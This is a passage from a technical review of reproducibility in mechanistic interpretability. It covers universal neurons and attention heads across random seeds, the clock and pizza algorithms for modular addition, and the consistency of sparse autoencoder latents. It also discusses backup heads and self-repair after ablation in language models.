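Here $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in one of that model's layers. A neuron counted as universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons met this threshold, just over 1%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

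The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Many were active on a single word, and for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, at least one neuron responded to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. A neuron's best match also tended to be at a similar depth. The strong form holds for a small minority of neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues took as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

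The share of universal neurons depends heavily on the definition, and they say that no threshold is principled. A neuron that correlates at 0.8 with its best match doesn't count as universal if a random mixture reaches 0.4, even though the other network clearly has the information. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training and tried three thresholds. At 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons passed the threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. These shares had risen a little since step 100,000, and more than 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

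Nandan and colleagues also found that setting universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions considerably, whereas ablating all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, had little effect. The second result is hard to believe of GPT-2 small, which can't do the IOI task without the MLPs after the first. Universal neurons plausibly do matter, especially in the first layer, where ablating them did by far the most damage, but the comparison with non-universal neurons needs checking.

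A weaker form of universality holds for many more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their direct effect on the output. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years, become more and more common. At the very end, neurons that lower the logits of such a set suddenly outnumber them. This pattern was very consistent across all five seeds and largely held in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A researcher can therefore predict roughly where each kind of neuron will be in a retrained model, but usually can't find a counterpart for a particular neuron.

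### Attention heads

Circuits such as the one for IOI consist of attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 24 kinds of small transformer, with two, four or eight layers, from 50 seeds each. They also trained GPT-2 small from five seeds with each of two optimisers, for a total of 1,210 networks.

They compared heads by their attention patterns. On a given prompt, a head's pattern is a table with a row for each token, showing how much weight the head puts on that token and each earlier one. The table has the same layout in every network, so no alignment is necessary. To score a head, they

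1. computed the cosine similarity between its table and that of every head in the same layer of a second network, averaged over 100 prompts;
2. kept the best match;
3. averaged the best matches over all the other seeds.

A score of 1 means that every other network has a head in that layer with the same pattern. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The least stable layer was around the middle in all the eight- and twelve-layer models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. For most heads, the best match was at the same depth, though in the middle layers it was more often a layer or so away.

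These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated heads would be. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the previous token. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, the two agree only in the first two rows, so their similarity is $2/T$, which is 0.40 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall is probably due to longer prompts lowering the similarity score between heads with different fixed patterns, as in this example.

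The dip in the middle layers has a similar complication, because it is partly a sign of specialisation. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while middle-layer heads are the most distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer attend to the same thing, each will have a good match in another network, because several heads may share one match. A specialised head can match well only with its one counterpart. The dip is no less of a problem for circuit research, which is mostly about specialised heads.

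The claim that unstable heads matter more in deep layers has weaker support. Bali and colleagues ablated each head, measured how much worse the network predicted text, and correlated this with the head's stability within each layer. The correlations became more negative with depth, but Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. Each correlation comes from only 8, 12 or 16 heads, and with eight heads a correlation must be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The plain-language summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* makes a more cautious claim than the abstract, limiting it to some deeper layers.

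The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which would explain how networks with different heads can give similar outputs. However, Bali and colleagues measured the two differently. For the residual stream they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities among prompts matches between two networks and ignores rotations of the activation space. A CKA score of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a cosine similarity of 0.7. CKA can also be high for unrelated data if there are few examples and many dimensions. For two unrelated sets of 100 random vectors in 512 dimensions, the simplest version gives about 0.84. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the inflation should be smaller, but a baseline would be useful here as well.

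### Did weight decay make heads more universal?

Bali and colleagues noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 designs with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (In a two-layer network the correlation is always 1 or −1, because two points lie on a line.) Weight decay keeps weights small, so they trained every design twice, once using the optimiser Adam without weight decay and once using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1.

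With weight decay, stability clearly increased in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in every model without MLPs. It increased only slightly in the two- and four-layer models with MLPs. The networks predicted text about as well with weight decay as without it. Bali and colleagues call the improvement in stability substantial, but they show it in charts and give no average figure.

The comparison between optimisers is cleanest in the models with up to eight layers, which used the same learning rate for both. For GPT-2 small, the published learning rates are 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW, so either the learning rate or the weight decay could have caused the difference.

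Weight decay could also raise the score for a less interesting reason. Smaller query and key weights bring a head's raw attention scores closer together, which spreads its attention more evenly, and evenly spread patterns resemble one another. Consider the first-token and previous-token heads again, on a fifty-token prompt. If each puts half its attention on its main token and spreads the rest evenly, their similarity rises from 0.04 to 0.24, though they still specialise in different things. Bali and colleagues show that AdamW kept the heads' outputs smaller, but this doesn't show whether attention became more even. Subtracting the similarity between unrelated heads, much as Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline for neurons, would help distinguish the two explanations.

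Until somebody does that, the result is good evidence that weight decay makes attention patterns more alike across seeds in these small models, but it is not evidence that the networks learn the same circuits.

### Same time, different place

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied one simple kind of head in detail. A "1-back" head attends to the previous token, as two of the heads in the IOI circuit do. Its score is the average attention that each token pays to the one before:

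$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Trott calculated this for every attention head in four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using text from ten English stories. Each size was trained with nine seeds and measured at 16 points in training.

The highest score in each network rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. Trott correlated the rise over training between pairs of networks, and the correlation averaged 0.99 for networks of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

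Any two rising curves correlate to some extent, but 0.99 is high even for rising curves. If two networks switched abruptly from 0 to 1, one at the eleventh of the 16 checkpoints and the other at the twelfth, the correlation would be only 0.87. The networks trained from different seeds therefore developed this kind of head at very nearly the same time, as far as the spacing of the checkpoints can show.

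The heads were less consistent in where they formed. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Across model sizes, there was some sign that they were most common in the middle layers, but they had no reliable location. The evidence therefore suggests that retrained networks develop the same attention pattern at the same time in training, but not reliably in the same component or layer. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate any of them, so it remains open whether they play the same role in each network.

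Attending to the previous token is also about the easiest useful behaviour for a language model to learn. Trott therefore chose it as a case where generalisation should work if it works anywhere.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks with different parts might still learn the same algorithm, which is the form of universality that Barez and colleagues considered better supported. But in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks learn different algorithms for a simple task, modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 is 1 on a 12-hour clock. Their networks added numbers modulo 59.

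Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found one algorithm, the clock. The network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ sets the spacing. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles, using identities such as

$$\cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb = \cos w(a+b)$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the sum.

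The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is inside the circle, at

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line, or slice of pizza, the midpoint is in. The MLP does this by doubling the angle. It can do so approximately with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The score for $c$ is then

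$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor means that the pizza depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a 12-hour clock, the correct answer to four sums that all make 8 gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which can't be used to work out their sum. Networks solve this problem by using several circles with different spacings, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

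Zhong and colleagues could therefore use the outputs to tell the algorithms apart. When they restricted a network with constant attention to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. They also compared the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the two inputs. The pizza algorithm averages the inputs, so the two gradients should match, whereas the clock algorithm multiplies them, so the gradient for each input depends on the other. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in a standard transformer, which used the clock.

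Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza depends mostly on its architecture, not its seed. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the normal attention a network kept and how wide it was, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Networks with more attention tend to learn the clock, and wider networks tend to learn the pizza. Initialisation also matters, they report, and some networks may use a clock on one circle and a pizza on another. But the main lesson is that small changes in architecture can affect whether a finding carries over from one model to another.

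Networks can also learn algorithms other than the two named ones. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% represented the numbers on circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those algorithms unexplained.

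*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) replies that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm at a more abstract level, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 5 is the only number below 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, a group of neurons responds at intervals of 59/15, or about 3.9, so it roughly tracks the remainder after division by 4. Other groups have other intervals, and the right answer is the one consistent with all of the groups. The same description fits a clock network.

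Both accounts can be right because they explain different things. The abstract description explains why several circles are better than one in either kind of network, but it doesn't predict that a pizza restricted to one circle will fail on 1 + 7 while a clock will not. Even "pizza" is a fairly abstract label. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the MLP's outputs on every input to establish that it doubles the angle, but did not explain how its neurons do this. Whether two networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is, and anyone claiming universality should specify the level of detail.

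### What a finding in one network can claim

Suppose a researcher finds a previous-token head in layer 3 of one small Pythia model. The studies above support some predictions about a retrained copy much better than others.

| Prediction about the retrained network | Support |
|---|---|
| The head with the same number will do it | None; the numbering is arbitrary |
| A head in layer 3 will do it | Weak; it may be in layer 4 |
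| Some head will attend this way | Good |
| The head will appear around step 1,000 | Good |
| The head will have the same role in a larger algorithm | Untested |

Even the third prediction is doubtful for a more specialised head in the middle of a deep network, because Bali and colleagues' results suggest that such heads often have only a partial match in a network trained from another seed.

The number of seeds limits how much anyone can claim. If a fraction $q$ of retrained networks would contain a mechanism, the chance of finding it in all $n$ of the networks examined is $q^n$. The smallest $q$ that keeps this chance at 5% or more is $0.05^{1/n}$:

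| Networks examined, all with the mechanism | Share of retrained networks that could have it, at the lowest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 50 | 94% |

A circuit found in one network could therefore occur in almost any fraction of networks trained with other seeds. Five seeds are enough to show that a mechanism isn't a rare accident, but not that nearly every network has it. These figures also apply only to networks with the same architecture and training data, and the clock and pizza algorithms show that even a modest change in architecture can matter a lot.

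Bali and colleagues warn that circuits nobody has tested across seeds may be "stochastic artifacts". The warning is fair for claims about transformers in general, but a claim about one network doesn't need support from other seeds. Companies deploy a single trained network, and whoever monitors it needs to know what that network does. Trott grants that generalisation doesn't matter to a researcher who wants only to describe an individual model, but argues that interpretability as a field usually aims for more. For most models, nobody outside the developer can check whether a finding holds across seeds, because the developer has released only one set of weights.

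## Retraining the sparse autoencoder

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a different random seed can produce different latents, even if the network under study stays the same. Suppose a researcher finds a latent for legal citations in one SAE, retrains it with a new seed, and finds nothing like that latent. Both SAEs learned from the same activations, so the difference must come from the SAE training. Either the latent was an accident of one run, or the two SAEs describe the same activations in different ways.

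### Why one objective has many solutions

The standard SAE objective is the squared error of the reconstruction $Dz$ plus the penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where the encoder computes the coefficients as $z = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b)$. Training keeps every column of $D$ at length 1. Otherwise, doubling a column and halving its coefficient would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A TopK SAE has no penalty and instead keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation.

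Reordering the columns does not change the objective, and this ambiguity is harmless. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts features as fully recovered if the SAE finds them in any order, even with unused entries added. Ambiguity about the directions is more serious.

Suppose that the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that the dictionary has four entries, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes. (Each axis needs two entries because coefficients can't be negative.) The SAE can reconstruct every activation exactly. If the axes sit at an angle $\theta$, an activation at angle $\varphi$ has the penalty

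$$|\cos(\varphi - \theta)| + |\sin(\varphi - \theta)|$$

The average over the circle is $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, for every $\theta$. Two runs can therefore choose different axes and do equally well, and more data won't break the tie. They still recover the same plane. The penalty favours particular axes only if the activations do:

| Where the activations lie | Average penalty, axes at 0° and 90° | Average penalty, axes at 45° and 135° |
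|---|---|---|
| Evenly around the circle | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Only along 0° and 90° | 1.00 | 1.41 |

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. The theorem requires that no two different lists of coefficients, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, produce the same activation. If this condition holds, and if the reconstruction is exact and the data are varied enough, then any two dictionaries that fit the data must be the same up to the order and scale of their directions. Three directions in one plane break the condition for $k = 2$, because each pair can produce any point in the plane.

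The theorem also sets a demanding standard for "varied enough." For $d$ latents with $k$ active at a time, it uses $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ specially chosen activations. A toy dictionary with $d = 16$ and $k = 3$ needs 940,800, and one with $d = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$ needs a number with more than 360 digits. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered the toy dictionary almost perfectly from only 50,000 samples, so the requirement is far stricter than necessary. But the theorem can't guarantee that an SAE trained on a language model will be consistent.

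### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP block in Pythia 160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. To compare them, Paulo and Belrose

1. gave every latent in one SAE its own partner in the other, choosing the pairs that made the decoder directions as similar as possible on average (the Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing);
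2. did the same for the encoder directions;
3. counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 latents shared only 42% of them across training runs on Pythia. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Chance doesn't explain the matches, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to a given latent.

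An arbitrary choice of axes can fail the 0.7 cut-off in three dimensions but not in two. Two sets of perpendicular axes in a plane always pass, because the nearest axis is at most 45° away and the cosine of 45° is 0.71. In three dimensions, one set can be rotated so that no cosine exceeds 0.67. The two runs would then share no latents by this standard, even though they recover the same space equally well.

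Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs in total. About 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, the share without a counterpart would be $0.58^8$, or about 1%. Some latents must therefore recur in nearly every run and others in almost none.

Bigger dictionaries had less overlap, and so did TopK SAEs that allowed more active latents. Longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with an $L_1$ penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

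Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of data separately from that of reconstruction quality. They compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B activations with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAEs, but for a TopK variant only 2% of latents counted as shared. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction levels off may therefore stop long before the latents have settled.

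Even these percentages may be too high for independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same initial weights.

Latents that don't recur can still have clear meanings. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the latent is active. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and was active on characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents that recurred in more of the SAEs had higher scores, so a high score is some evidence that another run would find the same latent.

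### Stability of individual latents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the initial weights. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they estimated the probability that it reappears:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at cosine} \ge 0.7}{95}$$

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75. This isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder and used a smaller dictionary on a different model.

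To find out which latents matter, the researchers set random groups of latents to zero. Unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which gave the unstable group about 1.6 times as many activations. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones damaged it substantially. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token predictions when they fed the altered reconstructions back into the model.

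This is probably because a latent that activates often and strongly contributes more to the training objective, so training is more likely to find it every time. The average loss over ordinary text is also a poor measure of how much latents for rare events matter. A latent that is active only on requests for help with a crime could hardly affect that average, but a safety researcher might care about it more than any other.

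Automatic descriptions of unstable latents contain the word "substring" more often than those of stable latents (39% versus 11%) and the word "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%). Unstable latents tend to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Training for longer reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Stability distinguished a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights, which automatic interpretability scores fail to do reliably.

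### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues then checked whether the unstable latents behave like the axes in the plane. They built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general position and 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 nearly every time. The other latents reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although they covered similar subspaces from run to run.

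In GPT-2, individual unstable latents vary unpredictably from one SAE to another, but their directions occupy much the same region. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents account for other runs' unstable latents almost as well as for its own. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their direction in one SAE worked about equally well on a new SAE.

However, the region is much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is between 450 and 500, or 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Part of this gap may come from the number of latents, since 1,600 directions generally spread less evenly over 768 dimensions than 8,600 do. A random subspace with 450 to 500 dimensions would also contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The evidence supports a common region but doesn't identify small groups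 of latents that each share a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability.

### Making consistency a design goal

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and design SAEs to achieve it. If latents change between runs, researchers have to reinterpret them each time, and circuits built from them are hard to replicate. They answer the objection that SAE latents are only a useful description by arguing that a description is more useful if its parts are stable.

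Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity after the best one-to-one pairing. It reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, which they offer as evidence that consistency is achievable. This is a best case, because they chose the settings with the highest consistency for each SAE type. It is also compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is a share of latents rather than an average cosine. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, the average would be 0.69 and no latent would count as shared.

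Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs with an $\lVert z \rVert_1$ penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Dead latents, which are never active, may explain part of the disagreement. If 20% of latents are dead and match at 0.1 while the others match at 0.9, the average falls to 0.74. Many latents in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs were rarely active.

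Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison shows what stability can cost at similar sparsity:

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

(Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary for several values of $k$, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.)

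In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice they average cluster centres, and a relaxed version allows small deviations. They report much better stability on image models, with no loss of reconstruction quality for the relaxed version.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the improvement to something else. Every archetypal run starts with its dictionary equal to the same cluster centres, so the runs agree perfectly before training begins. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start and measured the distance between runs (one minus the average matched cosine) on Pythia-160M:

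| SAE | Distance between runs | Reconstruction ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, starting from the cluster centres | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared initialization was more stable and more accurate than the archetypal SAE. In a separate experiment with random initializations, ordinary SAEs also converged faster, reaching a distance of about 0.17 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.35 for archetypal SAEs. These experiments cover few settings, but they show that agreement between trained SAEs is evidence about the data only if the runs started from different initializations.

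In *Aligned Training* (2026), the same researchers propose a milder restriction that makes the product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions equal to 1. They report better stability and generally better reconstruction in Pythia 160M and Gemma-2-2B, so improving consistency may not always worsen reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues instead collected the latents that recur across many SAEs and briefly trained a new SAE from them. This avoided most of the loss in reconstruction, but it requires training the other SAEs first.

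### Artefact or arbitrary description?

Some unstable latents are probably artefacts. Brzozowski and Chung found that many latents in ordinary SAEs have encoder and decoder directions nearly at right angles, so the direction the SAE detects has little to do with the one it writes. Such latents in the SAE they examined tended to be missing from a second, larger SAE.

Training artefacts can't fully explain the less stable directions, because artefacts wouldn't keep appearing in the same region of activation space. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAE of recurring latents further, some of its directions also drifted towards less stable ones. This suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction, even if no particular choice of them is special.

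A latent may also fail to recur because the dictionary is the wrong size. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features, the SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because each run used the spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, no run could represent every feature, and agreement fell to 0.60. The Supreme Court latent could be a real feature that the other SAE had too few latents to represent.

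A researcher can't distinguish these cases with a single SAE, so Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds and treating the latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several. If a latent recurs across independently started runs, a researcher has some reason to name that direction. If only its subspace recurs, the researcher should ablate the whole subspace, because the result won't depend on which axes the SAE learned. Intervening on one unstable direction can still show how the network responds to that direction, but not that the direction is a separate feature in the network.

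## Dropout and backup behaviour

When a researcher ablates part of a network, later parts may change what they do, and the measured effect then includes their response. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, they expected to severely impair the IOI circuit, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now promoting the correct name, and the eight with the largest effect were labelled backup name movers. One suspected cause was dropout, a form of regularisation that sets a random fraction of activations to zero at each training step, because backup components could limit the errors this causes.

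### The hypothesis in the IOI paper

The dropout hypothesis comes from the IOI paper, in which Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout caused the compensation by optimising the model to withstand faulty parts. They did not test this, and in an appendix they say that both the reason for the compensation and its mechanism are unclear.

Earlier work on image classifiers made the idea plausible. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network can guard against dropout by copying information to several units. If dropout removes each unit with probability 0.1, the information is lost one time in ten with one copy, one time in a hundred with two, and one time in a thousand with three. Training encourages only enough copies to protect against the dropout rate used, so the protection should fail when someone removes a larger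 share of the units.

To test this, they trained small networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then set more and more units to zero. Accuracy on the training images hardly fell until the share of zeroed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three rates. The experiment didn't include a dropout rate of zero, so it doesn't show how much of the robustness came from dropout.

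These copies differ from backup heads, which change their output when another head is missing. If two units each always add 1.0 to a logit, removing one lowers the logit by 1.0 and the other's output doesn't change. The usual form of dropout in transformers sets individual numbers in a layer's output to zero, which weakens every head in the layer a little rather than removing whole heads. Some transformers also apply dropout to attention weights, which can cut a head off from a single token and is closer to what Wang and colleagues did.

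The eight backup heads are also a mixed group. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one prefers the first mention of the subject, and one attends to the second mention and lowers the subject's logit. Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have responded to the ablation of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, because heads can't affect other heads in the same layer or earlier ones. Their output is the same with or without the ablation, and only later MLPs and normalisation could have changed its effect on the logits. They presumably count as backup heads because Wang and colleagues chose the group by its effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown.

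### Direct effect and total effect

Two measures of a component's importance come apart when later components respond. The direct effect is how much the logit changes if a researcher replaces the component's output but holds every other component at its normal value. The total effect is how much the logit changes if the later components are free to react, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

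$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect.

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit, and a later head B normally adds nothing but adds 1.5 when A is ablated. Ablating A then lowers the logit by 0.5, so the self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, or 75% of A's direct effect.

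| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | 2.0 |

A researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that A matters a little and B not at all, although the model loses four times as much without both heads as it does without A alone. A head that adds 1.0 and has no backup would look twice as important as A. An automated circuit search with a cut-off of 0.6 would discard both A and B if it tested each separately in the intact model.

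Rushing and Nanda think repair does limited damage to circuit research, because a circuit only has to include the right heads, not rank them. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they often stay above the cut-off even when their importance is greatly underestimated. This argument is reasonable when repair is partial, but weak when repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers, or when its extent differs a lot between heads near the cut-off.

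### Self-repair without dropout

If dropout is the cause, a model trained without it should have no backup heads. An informal early test, described in an internet forum comment, used GPT-Neo, an open language model. The commenter fed it ten random tokens followed by the same ten, and found four heads in layer 6 that attend like induction heads. Ablating head 6.1 made the model's predictions worse, and ablating the other three made them better. But once 6.1 was ablated, ablating the other three also made the predictions worse. The model apparently used these heads differently when 6.1 was missing.

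The commenter's impression was that compensation also occurs without dropout, but to a lesser extent. The experiment gives some support for compensation without dropout, but the claim that it is weaker rests on comparing two models that differ in much more than dropout and were tested on different tasks. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, so weak compensation among GPT-Neo's induction heads might be due more to the kind of head than to how the model was trained.

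McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) provide much stronger evidence in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout or related methods that skip whole layers at random. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its value on other prompts and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

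Ablating the attention heads in layer 18, for example, made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the attention heads and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The share due to attention fell with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost the entire response came from the MLPs.

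McGrath and colleagues write that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It does show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but it doesn't establish what produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, since two networks can arrive at similar behaviour for different reasons. The 70% doesn't measure how strong backup heads are without dropout, because it includes the MLPs that merely stopped pushing the answer down, and because the experiment removed whole layers of heads.

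Backup behaviour is harder to explain in models trained without dropout. A deployed model never loses a layer, so protection against losing one seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, and that this "natural dropout" would favour networks that can compensate. They stress that this is conjecture.

### Normalisation and erasure

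Both experiments so far used narrow sets of inputs. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in models from the Pythia, Llama and GPT-2 families on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model, and found self-repair in many later layers of every model. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Part of what they measured involves no other head or neuron. Before a model turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a scaling factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no later components to influence, the change in the logit is

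$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a logit is 10, a head contributes 1.0 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.20 and the second is −1.02, so ablation lowers the logit by 0.82 instead of 1.0. By the definition above, this counts as repairing 18% of the loss, although all the other components behave exactly as before.

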